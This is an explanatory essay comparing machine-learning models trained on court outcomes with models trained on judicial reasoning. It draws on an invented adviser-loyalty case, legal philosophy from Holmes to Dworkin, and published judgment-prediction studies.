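# Learning from judicial reasoning versus learning only from case outcomes

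## What a court decision contains and how a model can learn from it

When a court decides a case, it usually publishes the outcome (who won and what the court ordered) and the reasons for it. A machine-learning model can learn from either. In outcome training, the model reads a description of the case and predicts the result, and the training signal reflects only whether the prediction matched the court's decision. In reasoning training, the signal also covers the rule the court applied, the earlier cases it followed, and the facts it thought mattered. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much reasoning training adds, and they draw on older arguments in legal philosophy about what anyone can learn from a decided case.

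Much of the work concerns judgment prediction, the task of predicting a court's decision from a description of the case. More recently, some researchers have sought to make AI systems in general handle a vague instruction the way a careful judge handles a vague rule. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and suggests, among other things, training on curated datasets of legal reasoning. It also notes that the pretraining data for large language models already includes extensive collections of case law. A language model has therefore probably been trained on many judicial opinions before it is given a legal task, so "outcome training" describes only the signal in the later training.

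### The parts of an opinion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a typical common-law judgment into five parts: the facts, the disputed legal issue, the reasoning on that issue, the ruling that settles it, and the result. (In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, court decisions are themselves part of the law.) Law teachers often split the reasoning into a rule and its application to the facts.

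An invented dispute, *Marsh v. Pell*, illustrates the parts of a court decision. Pell, a financial adviser, owes his client Marsh a duty of loyalty, a legal obligation to put her interests ahead of his own. He recommends a fund without mentioning that its manager pays him a commission on her purchase. The fund is a sensible choice and does well, but Marsh finds out about the commission and sues Pell for it.

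The issue is whether an adviser in Pell's position may keep the money. The court starts from the rule that a person who owes loyalty may not let his own interest conflict with his client's. Applying this rule, the court says that the commission gave Pell a reason to prefer this fund whatever its merits. It adds that the fund's good performance is no defence, because the duty guards against the temptation as well as the loss. It rules that an adviser who owes a client loyalty must hand over a commission he earns on a fund he recommends to her. The outcome is that Marsh wins and Pell pays. Near the end, the judge remarks that the result might be different if Marsh had known about the commission and agreed to it.

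Most of the work in writing a court decision goes into the reasoning. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, a multilingual benchmark from 2021, reports Swiss court clerks' estimates that roughly 10% of drafting time goes to the facts, 85% to the legal considerations and 5% to the outcome. In criminal cases, the shares are closer to 45%, 50% and 5%. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* still gives its models only the facts, because someone predicting a decision would not have the court's considerations.

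### What binds a later court

The ruling about commissions is the holding of *Marsh v. Pell*, the proposition of law that lawyers take the case to settle on its facts. The ratio decidendi is the part of a precedent's reasoning that binds later courts. In a simple case, the same sentence states both. The remark about consent is an obiter dictum, something the judge said in passing. Marsh had not consented, so the remark did not affect the decision. A later court may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

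A precedent is a decision on a disputed point of law that later courts treat as authority. In common-law systems, a lower court must respect a precedent even when it thinks the decision was wrong. Most cases set no precedent because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the parties agree about the law and dispute who did what. If Pell had denied receiving any commission, a reader could have learned about the evidence from a judgment for Marsh, but not about loyalty. A dataset of outcomes gives a win on the facts the same label as a win on a disputed point of law.

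Finding the ratio takes interpretation. Judges seldom mark it, and when they do state it, later courts do not treat the exact words as binding. In a standard teaching example, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The ruling could apply to makers of beverages, consumables, articles for human use, or anything that can injure if carelessly made. All of these descriptions fit the bottle, and mainly the court's reasoning favours one level of generality over another. The scope of "commission" in *Marsh v. Pell* is unclear in the same way. If the fund manager had sent Pell on holiday instead of paying him, the outcome of the actual case would not settle whether Pell loses, but the passage about temptation suggests that he does.

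Later courts can also decline to follow a precedent because the new case differs from it in a way that matters, which lawyers call distinguishing. Suppose a second invented adviser, Reyes, earns the same sort of commission but tells his client beforehand, and she agrees in writing. The first court's holding, as worded, clearly covers his case. The second court may still rule for Reyes because his client consented, even if it is too junior to overrule *Marsh v. Pell*.

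The new ruling must keep every element of the old one (the loyalty, the recommended fund, the commission) and add at least one more, and the first case must still come out the same way under it. The court can therefore add the condition that there was no consent, since Marsh never gave any. It can't add the condition that the fund did badly, because Marsh won even though her fund did well. Someone who had learned only the holding would have got Reyes's case wrong, but a reader of the whole opinion would have found a hint in the obiter dictum.

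### Three training records from one case

A developer who wants to train a model on *Marsh v. Pell* can cut the opinion down in several ways.

| Record | What the model reads | What the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with outcome | Pell owed Marsh loyalty, recommended a fund, took a commission, did not mention it; the fund did well | Judgment for Marsh |
| Facts with holding | The same facts | An adviser who owes a client loyalty must hand over a commission he earns on a fund he recommends to her |
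| Facts with reasons and outcome | The same facts | The rule on conflicting interests, why the fund's performance is no defence, the remark on consent, then judgment for Marsh |

Published datasets often include little of a court's reasoning. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023) defines a precedent as a description of facts paired with a judgment, which consists of a statute article, a charge and a prison term. A common-law lawyer would hardly recognise that as a precedent, though the article number reveals a little of the court's reasoning. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), a project on Indian courts, uses two sets of training instructions. In the first, the model must give only a 1 or a 0, for or against the party bringing the case. In the second, it must also give an explanation, which several of the instructions require it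 to build from significant sentences in the case facts. Identifying significant facts is part of legal reasoning, but it leaves out the legal rule that makes them significant.

The facts column can reflect the judge's decision. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) points out that "the facts" in law are what the judge finds after hearing the evidence, and the judge usually settles them only on reaching judgment, so nobody has them in advance. The judge's account also tends to give prominence to the facts that support the decision. A judge who has decided for Marsh, for example, will mention the commission early.

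*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hints of the outcome in a summary of the facts help a model predict it. The researchers paired each of 33,158 claims, from 13,253 UK Employment Tribunal decisions, with a summary of the facts written by a language model told to leave out the outcome. Human experts still saw signs of the result in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims. A simple classifier using only 200 suspect three-word phrases, such as "respondents failed to", predicted outcomes better than law PhD students working from the same summaries. Yet when the researchers removed those phrases and trained again, accuracy hardly fell.

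That second finding is encouraging for outcome training, but a language model had picked the 200 phrases. On a sample of 30, its sorting matched one legal reviewer's only 67% of the time and another's only 53%, so other giveaway phrases may well have remained. Either way, a record of facts and outcome taken from a published opinion already contains traces of the court's reasons.

### The training objectives

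Write x for the facts, y for the outcome and z for the reasons. Outcome training adjusts the model to maximize

log p(y | x),

summed over all the cases: the log of the probability that the model gives to the actual outcome once it has read the facts. If the model gives "judgment for Marsh" a probability of 0.9, it scores log 0.9, about −0.11; at 0.5 it scores −0.69. Why it leaned towards Marsh makes no difference to the score. The signal is also thin. With wins, losses and other results in the proportions Watson and colleagues report, one label carries at most about 1.4 bits of information.

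Adding the reasons changes the objective to

log p(z, y | x) = log p(z | x) + log p(y | x, z).

The first term on the right rewards the model for producing the court's reasons from the facts, and the second rewards it for producing the outcome from the facts and reasons together. The second is usually easy, because once a court has explained why good performance is no defence, there is little doubt who wins. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first term, because a model facing a new case has to write its own z, and a bad z can lead to the wrong y. Training on outcomes alone maximises p(y | x), which is the sum of p(z, y | x) over every possible z. If Marsh won, this training raises the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in a win for Marsh, regardless of which of them the model favours.

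Both objectives have the model copy a known target. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own reasoning and answer, and a reward tells it how well it did. An outcome reward is 1 if the final answer matches the court's and 0 otherwise. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes this as "a single coarse signal" for a long chain of reasoning. The alternative is to reward each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual form,

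r_t = log q(z_t is correct | x, z_1, …, z_t),

where z_t is step number t and q is a second model's estimate that the step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far.

Suppose a model reasons that Pell must pay because the fund lost money, and concludes "judgment for Marsh". The conclusion is correct, but the fund made money. An outcome reward gives the model full credit, whereas a competent grader of steps would mark the mistake. According to the textbook, however, a grader that rewards plausible-looking steps will teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable, and such steps are common in legal writing.

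Outcome rewards can improve the intermediate steps more than this example suggests. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that judge whether a given solution is right. These models tend to check the solution's steps before giving a verdict, and since careful checking leads to more correct verdicts, rewarding only the verdict can strengthen the checking. The argument requires that the validity of the steps determine the outcome, which is more often true of a calculation than of a lawsuit, where only two parties can win and a bad argument quite often leads to the right one.

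### Three practices under one name

"Training on legal reasoning" can mean imitating the text of opinions, grading reasoning steps, or training on explanations that another model wrote. Evidence for one of these methods may not apply to the others.

Imitation uses z as the court published it. The model learns what judges write, including obiter dicta, habits of style, and any reason a judge gave for show. Process supervision, which grades the steps of reasoning, needs no judicial text, but it needs someone who can tell whether a step is right. That is fairly easy in arithmetic, but two good lawyers might disagree about whether the step from "commission" to "temptation" in *Marsh v. Pell* holds when the amount is trivial. Most results on process supervision come from mathematics.

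Another model can easily generate explanations where a dataset lacks them. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *JPO* that most judgment-prediction datasets give facts and final labels but little of the reasoning between them. For Chinese criminal cases, they had a large language model write a rationale in four steps (facts, statute, charge, sentence). They then trained smaller models to reproduce the rationale and the outcome together, again using the objective log p(z, y | x), and trained them further with reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the reward weight was for legal prediction, mainly whether the statutes, charge and sentence matched the court's. A small share was for including all four steps at sufficient length, and the rest was for whether each step fitted the next.

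This method does not use the judges' own explanations. The teacher model had the correct outcome when it wrote its rationales, so, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge, they may be rationalizations built to fit that outcome. The scores for whether the reasoning steps fit together are also built from outcome labels, because they come from statistics on which statutes, charges and sentences go with which facts and with each other. Still, the scores correlated at between 0.64 and 0.72 with the ratings that three legal experts gave to reasoning steps on 800 test cases. An improvement from this method shows that structured explanations help a model predict, but it is little evidence of whether the reasons of actual courts would help.

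### Where the two sides part

People disagree about whether outcomes reveal the rule. Supporters of outcome training can argue that enough adviser cases, with and without consent and with good and bad funds, will show what courts respond to. Critics can reply that many rules fit the same list of winners, and that the cases that would distinguish those rules may never have reached a court.

Another test is whether reasons help a model with new cases. Kolt and colleagues discuss AI assistants that carry out financial transactions for their users and might owe them something like an adviser's loyalty, including disclosure of conflicts of interest. No adviser case in the training data is quite like that. Training on reasons is worthwhile here if the passage on temptation helps a model see that an assistant steering its user towards a paying seller raises the same problem as Pell, and a model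 trained only on outcomes does not see it.

An opinion may also not give the judge's real reasons. Suppose the judge disliked Pell's manner in the witness box, decided against him for that reason, and then wrote an opinion based on loyalty. A model trained on that rationalization learns how judges justify results, which may still be worth learning, but not how they reach them.

Datasets often lack the courts' reasons because the dataset makers left them out. Researchers can recover those reasons from the opinions, unless the court issued only a one-line order that gave none.

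## The case for learning from outcomes

Clients consult lawyers mainly to find out what a court will make them do. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, built a theory of law on that observation in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He told law students that the object of their study was prediction, and by "law" he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". To keep moral words such as "duty" from distorting their predictions, he advised them to look at the law as a bad man would, who cares nothing for his neighbours' ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail.

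On this view, a fact matters if it changes the prediction. A client may mention that he wore a white hat when he made a contract, but his lawyer leaves this out because the court will act the same way whatever he wore. A statistician would call this dropping a variable that does not improve the prediction.

Holmes also distrusted the way judges explain their decisions, because "you can give any conclusion a logical form." A court can always read an unwritten condition into a contract, but it does so because of some belief about business practice or good policy, which the judge may not be aware of holding. Holmes suspected that fear of socialism had unconsciously influenced judges in England and America. If he was right, an honest opinion can leave out the actual grounds of a decision, though the outcome still reflects them.

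His views only partly support outcome training, though. He thought a body of law was more civilized when people could state the grounds for each rule, and he criticized judges for leaving those grounds unstated. He also based his predictions on law reports, including the judges' opinions in them.

### Studying what judges do

Herman Oliphant turned the suspicion into a research programme. He was an American legal realist, one of a group of scholars in the 1920s and 1930s who thought that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and much less to the rules they cite. *Stare decisis*, the Latin name for following precedent, means standing by what was decided. In his address *A Return to Stare Decisis* (1928), Oliphant complained that lawyers had come to stand by what judges had said instead. He dismissed opinions as "vague and shifting rationalizations", in a passage that Goodhart quoted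 and disputed in *Case Law in England and America* (1930). Oliphant wanted scholars to study which way judges decide, because the decisions record "the battered experiences of judges among brutal facts".

Oliphant's best example concerned promises not to compete. Two lines of old cases seemed to conflict, with some courts enforcing such promises and others refusing. Oliphant ignored the opinions and sorted the cases by their facts. Courts had refused to enforce promises that employees made not to compete with their employer after leaving, but had enforced promises that sellers of a business made not to compete with the buyer. According to Oliphant, none of the opinions hinted at this distinction, yet the courts had followed it reliably. A model trained on facts and outcomes could find the pattern, whereas a model trained to imitate the opinions might learn only the apparent contradiction.

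Goodhart, an American-born lawyer who edited England's *Law Quarterly Review*, criticized Oliphant's "return" by comparing it to Rousseau's return to a state of nature that had never existed. He thought Oliphant was really proposing the French system, in which a single decision binds nobody and court practice becomes a source of law only once repeated decisions agree.

The objection also applies to machine learning. A model fitted to thousands of outcomes learns the courts' practice, and one more case barely changes its predictions. But in a common-law system, one decision of the highest court can change the result of every later case like it. Someone who reads that opinion knows about the change the same day, while a model trained only on outcomes may need many more decisions before its predictions reflect the change.

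### The hunch before the opinion

In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, who had been a federal trial judge in Texas for eleven years, described how he decided hard cases. He went through all the material, thought it over, and then waited for a hunch, "that intuitive flash of understanding" that connects the question to the decision. After that, he searched for legal categories to support the result. He called the written explanation an "apologia".

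In one patent dispute, he told the lawyers that he would wait for his hunch, which then favoured the patent. He wrote an opinion so full of legal argument that both sides accepted the result. By his account, one lawyer was satisfied because the hunch was correct, and the other because of the opinion's wording.

Hutcheson also remembered judges who decided soundly but explained their decisions badly. Higher courts upheld their judgments, though hardly ever for the reasons the judges had given. Such cases are strong support for learning from outcomes, because a model trained on the trial judge's opinion would learn reasoning that the higher court replaced.

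His account is limited evidence because it is one man's recollection and covers difficult cases. He said that he decided plain ones more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. He had also just read the briefs and the authorities when the hunch came, so a good deal of legal reasoning may have gone into it. He added that the hunch sometimes stays with a judge throughout the writing, and that the opinions written this way are the ones that guide later judges. Experiments on judges are a better way than memoirs to measure how often opinions misreport the actual grounds for a decision.

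A hunch need not be arbitrary. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats intuition as a skill that repeatedly directs a person's attention to the right path. That description suits outcome training fairly well, because people usually judge a skill by its results and do not expect a skilled person to explain it fully.

### Goodhart's method

Goodhart rejected Oliphant's programme, but in the same year he published a method that also doesn't rely on the judge's reasons to find the binding part of a case. *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (1930) argues that a judge can reason badly and still create a good precedent. The judge's own statement of the rule isn't a safe guide either. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law*, an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, examines four reasons for that doubt: the opinion may state no rule, the rule may be too wide,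 it may be too narrow, or the judges of an appeal court may each state a different one.

Goodhart looked for the principle in the facts that the judge treated as material, together with the decision. His procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Take the facts as the opinion states them, even if the trial record contradicts them.
2. Strike out every fact that the judge treated as immaterial, either expressly or by leaving it out of the opinion.
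3. Strike out details of person, time, place, kind and amount, unless the judge said that they mattered.
4. Treat the remaining facts as material. If there is no opinion, treat everything in the record as material apart from the details in step 3.
5. Join the material facts to the decision. A later court bound by the case must reach the same result when the same material facts recur, unless the new case contains a further material fact.

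In *Marsh v. Pell*, step 2 removes the fund's good performance, because the court held that it was no defence. Step 3 removes the parties' names and the size of the commission. The remaining facts are that Pell owed loyalty, recommended the fund, took a commission and kept quiet about it. The principle is that he must pay on these facts. In the later case, Reyes told his client about his commission. The principle fits that case better than the judge's wording did, because it includes Pell's silence as a material fact. The method never uses the court's argument about temptation.

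But it does need the opinion. Without one, step 4 makes the fund's good performance material, and the case then covers only advisers whose recommendations turned out well. An adviser whose client lost money could argue, absurdly, that *Marsh v. Pell* does not bind him. A precedent can shrink almost to nothing this way. In the lecture *Precedent in English Law*, Leggatt (2024), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, describes how Lord Denning said that an earlier ruling about a paint shop might be binding for another such paint shop, but not for anything else.

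Goodhart's own example was *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s. A landowner had a reservoir built, the contractors were negligent, and water escaped and flooded a neighbour's mine. The landowner had to pay. A reader who knew only these facts and the outcome might conclude that landowners are liable for their contractors' negligence. But the judges treated the negligence as immaterial, so the case established that the landowner was liable even if nobody had been careless. The outcome fits both rules, but they give opposite results when a well-built reservoir bursts.

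Goodhart's method ignores the judge's arguments but relies on the judge to decide which facts are material. Lücke, who considers this the best theory of the ratio decidendi yet proposed, finds the word "material" ambiguous and would take it to mean important for justifying the decision. On that reading, it is hard to see how anyone could identify the material facts without following the justification, so the method would depend on most of the judge's reasons after all.

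An outcome learner can work out which facts matter without a judge's help by comparing many cases, as Oliphant did with promises not to compete. Goodhart needed the opinion because he wanted to draw a principle from a single case.

*What About the Precedent* (Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) tested Goodhart's view with models that used the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights to predict which articles of the human rights convention the court would find violated. One model also received the facts and outcomes of the precedents that the court cited, and another received the precedents' arguments and outcomes. The precedents' facts supplied 0.18 nats of information about the new case's outcome, and their arguments supplied 0.31 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The model without precedents assigned the correct combination of violations a probability of about 5.0%, as a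 geometric average. Precedent facts raised this to about 6.0%, and precedent arguments to about 6.9%.

The result favours reasons, but it is a rough test of Goodhart's theory. The "facts" section of a judgment mixes material and immaterial facts, and the judges' view of which ones mattered is in the arguments. The models also processed at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of precedent text per case. For six articles, including the right to life, the precedents' facts helped more than the arguments, but there were too few cases per article to be sure.

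### Outcomes as a training signal

Machine learning offers a more practical argument for outcomes, which is that every decided case has one, including the many that courts decide without a full opinion. A statistical learner also benefits from the large volume of cases that Goodhart complained about in 1930. He said American courts filled about 350 volumes of reports a year, far more than any lawyer could read, and he expected this to push American law away from the close study of single cases.

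Outcomes are also easy to check, since no lawyer has to grade them, and they are harder to fake than reasoning. A model can learn to imitate a judge's writing without learning how to decide cases. If copying a 4,000-word opinion takes even half a bit of information per word, the opinion carries 2,000 bits, compared with less than two for the outcome. Imitation training rewards the model for reproducing all 2,000 bits, including those that only reflect style. Some of them are what the learner needs, but the training objective does not distinguish them from the rest. Training only on outcomes does not reward the model for better prose.

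Some developers who train on reasoning still use outcomes to decide which reasoning to keep. *VERDICT* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Chinese criminal cases in which several language-model agents draft, check and revise a judgment. The system saves its reasoning on a past case as a precedent only if its final verdict matched the court's. The developers also used the courts' results to choose which of a teacher model's answers to train on.

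A good score is hard to fake, but a model can still get one by learning which side usually wins or by picking up hints of the result in the description of the facts.

### From the first prediction studies to current systems

Two studies made judgment prediction widely known. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) took 584 cases from the European Court of Human Rights under the convention's articles on inhuman treatment, fair trial and private life. The court had found a violation in half the cases for each article, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their classifier used short word sequences and clusters of related words from the published judgments and was right 79% of the time on average. The facts of the case were the most useful part of the text for prediction, which the researchers took as support for legal realism. But the court itself had written those facts, in the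 same document as its decision. The researchers also tested on a random tenth of the cases at a time, so the classifier could learn from later cases to predict earlier ones.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) set a stricter condition in predicting US Supreme Court decisions by limiting their model to information available before each decision. Their data ran from 1816 to 2015 and included about 28,000 case outcomes and 240,000 votes by individual justices. The model, a large collection of decision trees updated over time, correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of votes. Over the last hundred years of the data, it beat a strong baseline guess by nearly five percentage points.

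That model used coded information, such as the court the case came from, the general issue and the justices' voting records. It used no legal argument or narrative of the facts. Its forecasts would have been useful to Holmes's bad man, who only wants to know what the courts will do, but they are weak evidence that a model can learn legal rules from outcomes. Knowing how a justice tends to vote is little help in working out how the law treats a commission.

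Later systems use more text and predict better. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) trained neural networks on the facts of older European human rights cases and tested them on more recent ones. Their best model achieved an F1 score of 0.82 at predicting whether the court would find any violation, compared with 0.72 for a word-counting classifier like the 2016 one. F1 penalizes both false alarms and misses, and its maximum is 1. Current systems attempt more detailed predictions. Liao and colleagues' system predicts the statute articles, the charge and which of eleven ranges the prison term falls in. It achieved the best results so far on CAIL2018, a standard set of Chinese criminal cases, and also did well on a new set of cases from after its training period.

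Defenders of the outcome position have to show that a learner fitted to outcomes will decide unfamiliar cases acceptably. Good average accuracy is not enough to show this, because most test cases resemble cases in the training data. Liao and colleagues doubt that ordinary classifiers can meet this standard. They consider such classifiers brittle on new patterns of fact because the classifiers rely on common wording and structure. Holmes told a story about a similar failure by a Vermont justice of the peace, who had to decide a farmer's claim over a broken churn. The justice looked through the statutes, found nothing about churns, and gave judgment for the defendant.

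A fair test would therefore hold back whole kinds of case from training. A developer could train a model on cases about advisers who took cash, then test it on cases about advisers who accepted holidays, or about software that steers its users towards sellers who pay for the referral. If courts have already ruled on the held-back cases, the model's performance can count as acceptable when it agrees with the courts about as often as a competent lawyer would. Otherwise there is no outcome to check against, and someone has to judge the answer on its merits.

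## The case for learning from reasons

Supporters of training models on judicial reasoning expect a model trained only on outcomes to do worst on unfamiliar kinds of case. Any set of past results fits many rules, and those rules can lead to different results in the next case. The court's stated reason helps a reader tell which rule the court meant.

### Two rules for the same cases

Suppose courts have now decided three adviser cases. Pell kept quiet about his commission and had to pay. Reyes told his client, she agreed in writing, and he kept the money. A third adviser took only the fee his client had agreed to pay him, and he kept that too. At least two rules explain all three results:

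- **Secret profits:** an adviser must hand over any payment he receives because of a recommendation, unless the client agreed to it.
- **Temptation:** an adviser must hand over any payment that gave him a reason to make the recommendation, unless the client agreed to it.

A fourth adviser, Lind, recommends a fund and expects nothing for it. A year later the grateful fund manager sends him a payment, which he keeps without telling his client. Lind has to pay under the secret-profits rule but not under the temptation rule, because the payment can't have influenced advice he had already given.

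More cases won't help if the advisers in all of them arranged their commissions beforehand. Write S for the secret-profits rule, T for the temptation rule and D for the past outcomes. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between the two rules after a learner has seen D:

P(T | D) / P(S | D) = [P(D | T) / P(D | S)] × [P(T) / P(S)].

Both rules predict every outcome in D equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and the outcomes leave the learner's odds unchanged however many cases D contains. The learner then reads the passage about temptation in *Marsh v. Pell*. If a court that follows the temptation rule is nine times as likely to write such a passage as a court that follows the other rule, the odds in favor of the temptation rule increase ninefold.

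Both lawyers now know from the passage what to argue about, but it doesn't settle Lind's case. His client's lawyer could argue that advisers who are allowed to keep surprise gifts will soon come to expect them, and the holding as worded arguably covers Lind anyway.

A language model that read thousands of opinions in pretraining probably starts with sensible odds, P(T) / P(S), because it has seen what courts tend to write about loyalty. This is a good practical defense of outcome training, but anyone who makes it concedes the main point, since the model then gets its answer from reasons it read earlier.

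Real precedents have the same gap, as the case of the snail in the ginger beer showed. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, an introduction to legal reasoning, gives another example, *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which a New York court held a carmaker liable for an injury from a defective wheel. The facts and the result don't show whether the case is about wheels, cars or consumer goods. Schauer thinks Goodhart's method of looking for the material facts is little help, because a fact is material only under some rule. If that rule comes from outside the case, courts are using it, rather than the precedent, to decide later cases.

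Schauer himself mostly advises reading what the court said. If the judge in *MacPherson* had explained that buyers can't easily detect manufacturing flaws and that manufacturers can more easily insure against them, it would be much easier to apply the case to a snail in a bottle of ginger beer.

A stated reason rules out many possible rules but seldom leaves only one, because even an explicit rule can be interpreted in different ways. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. When the experimenters ran the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of traffic citations differed significantly.

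### Reasons as commitments

Schauer's second argument, which also appears in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, is that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one on other days when rain is forecast. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law against contraceptives on the ground that such laws restrict privacy. Lawyers could then rely on privacy in disputes that had nothing to do with contraception, most famously over abortion in *Roe v. Wade*.

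Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people rely on the reason, so the court is presumptively committed to following it in later cases, and a lawyer who wants the court to depart from it has to explain why. Even Holmes's bad man should therefore care about reasons, because he can learn from them how the court has committed itself to deciding future cases, which he can't learn from the outcome alone.

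Courts sometimes break these commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce agreements that kept homes from buyers of particular races. It reasoned that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when the state's courts enforce it. That reasoning would also have required the Court to strike down racial conditions in wills and the use of trespass law to remove sit-in protesters for racial reasons. The Court wasn't willing to go that far, and decided the sit-in cases without mentioning *Shelley*. It followed the reasoning of *Griswold* for longer, but overruled *Roe* in 2022.

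A model that assumed courts would follow the reasoning in *Shelley* would have made bad predictions for decades. A learner needs the outcomes of later cases to find out which reasons courts stand by. The commitment argument therefore supports training on reasons and outcomes together much more strongly than training on reasons alone.

It also helps explain why judges sometimes say so little in their opinions. The broader the reason, the more a court restricts itself in future cases whose facts it can't foresee, so a cautious court may keep its reasons narrow. Stevens (2020), in *Setting precedents without making norms?*, defends a version of this practice. She agrees that judges should publish their reasons, but argues that the common law sometimes develops better if they don't turn those reasons into a definite general rule. A developer who looks for a clear rule in every opinion will often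 not find one, and on her view the judge may have been right to leave it out.

### Which likenesses matter

The third argument is that lawyers often reason by analogy, and an analogy needs a principle behind it. The classic account, Levi's *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1948), describes three steps: the judge sees a similarity between an old case and a new one, states the rule of the old case, and applies it to the new one. Most of the difficulty is in the first step, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. Schauer's example is that vodka is like water to airport security staff but not to the officials who enforce the drinking age. The maxim that courts should treat like cases alike doesn't help, because, as Schauer observes in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, it is close to a tautology until someone supplies a standard of likeness.

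In the adviser cases, the standard comes from the passage on temptation, which covers a free holiday as well as cash. A model trained on outcomes will use whatever features separated winners from losers in its training data. If every losing adviser took cash and no winning adviser did, "received money" will predict every outcome in that data, even though it doesn't cover the holiday.

Legal philosophers disagree about how general the principle has to be. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) contrasts Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein. Dworkin's ideal judge lists principles that might explain the precedents, discards those that don't fit, and picks from the rest the one that shows the law in its best moral light. The last step is necessary because several principles can fit the precedents, just as two rules fit the adviser cases. Dworkin also used the example of courtesy, which a list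 of courteous acts isn't enough to teach, since the opposite acts may be courteous in another setting.

Sunstein distrusted grand principles. He accepted in 1993 that analogy requires "a theory of relevant similarities and differences", but thought judges could usually manage with a modest one. Two judges might disagree about whether loyalty matters because advisers promise it or because markets depend on it, yet agree that Pell must give up a secret commission. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement and values it because it lets people with different moral views live under the same law. In a 2001 article on artificial intelligence and legal reasoning, he conceded to Dworkin that choosing among analogies takes principles and theories.

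If Sunstein was right about how modest the principles can be, the narrow reasons in ordinary opinions are roughly all a model needs to be trained on. On Dworkin's view, a model that learned those reasons perfectly would still need moral judgment to choose between principles that fit them equally well.

Some scholars doubt that the principle has to come first. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) argues that an analogy starts with a perception of similarity, which depends on the lawyer's knowledge and training. *Legal Reason* (Weinreb, 2005) defends analogical reasoning as a valid form of thought that rests on an innate human ability to recognize the general in the particular. If they are right, an experienced judge may see that the holiday resembles the commission before being able to say why, and a model might learn to do the same from enough decided cases. This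 is the best reply to the third argument, but it is only a partial one because lawyers get much of their training from reading opinions.

### How judges decide and how they justify it

Hutcheson's admission that his hunch came before his legal argument seems to undermine all three arguments. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom answered this sort of objection in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) by distinguishing how a judge reaches a decision from how the judge justifies it. Hutcheson's hunch explains how he came to favour the patent, but lawyers could separately check whether the law supported it by reading his argument. Similarly, a drug's trial results are no less valid if a chemist got the idea for the drug from a dream.

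Under Wasserstrom's distinction, the case for learning from reasons has two versions. The first treats reasons as evidence of how judges think. The ninefold shift in the odds belongs to this version because it assumes that courts following different rules tend to write different passages. If judges write about temptation regardless of why they decided as they did, the ratio is 1 instead of 9, and the passage is no longer evidence of their actual grounds.

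In the second version, reasons are public norms, worth learning whatever caused the judge's vote. Even if the judge ruled against Pell because of his manner in the witness box, advisers, their lawyers and later courts will still have to work with the published passage on temptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes two kinds of authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it are good grounds for thinking it correct. It has practical authority if it affects what the law is, as precedents do. The judge's dislike of Pell would weaken the decision's theoretical authority but not its practical authority.

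Only the first version fails if opinions are rationalizations. Schauer thinks many opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid about how the judge reached the result, yet he still holds courts to the reasons they give. He also notes that judges talk of judgments that "will not write", results they favour but can't support on paper. When a judge gives up such a result, the need to justify it has changed the outcome, even though the hunch came first.

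But the second version can still learn judges' rationalizations. If judges bring up temptation mainly against advisers they dislike, a model trained on facts and reasons will learn that habit along with the norm. It also won't necessarily make better forecasts. A model of outcomes may be more useful to a client who wants to know what a particular court will do next month, while the norm is more useful to someone who wants an AI system to look after her savings.

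### Proposals for AI systems

Several researchers want AI systems to learn from law for roughly that second purpose, though most of their work so far consists of proposals. Nay (2023) points out in *Law Informs Code* that nobody can list in advance what an AI system should do in every situation. People who write contracts and statutes have the same problem, and they handle it partly with broad standards, such as loyalty, that courts and lawyers know how to apply to new facts. Nay wants AI systems to learn these methods of interpretation as well as the content of the law. He prefers law to ethical rules written by AI developers because law has democratic backing, though he grants that it partly reflects who has held political power.

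In his fiduciary study, Nay imagines an AI financial adviser that takes enormous risks when told to maximize a client's expected wealth at retirement. If it is told to maximize the chance of a comfortable minimum instead, it accumulates assets that are worth a fortune on paper but that the client can't sell without destroying their value. Nay proposes adding an instruction to serve as the client's fiduciary, someone who owes her the kind of loyalty Pell owed Marsh. He hopes this will cover the many failures that nobody thought to list.

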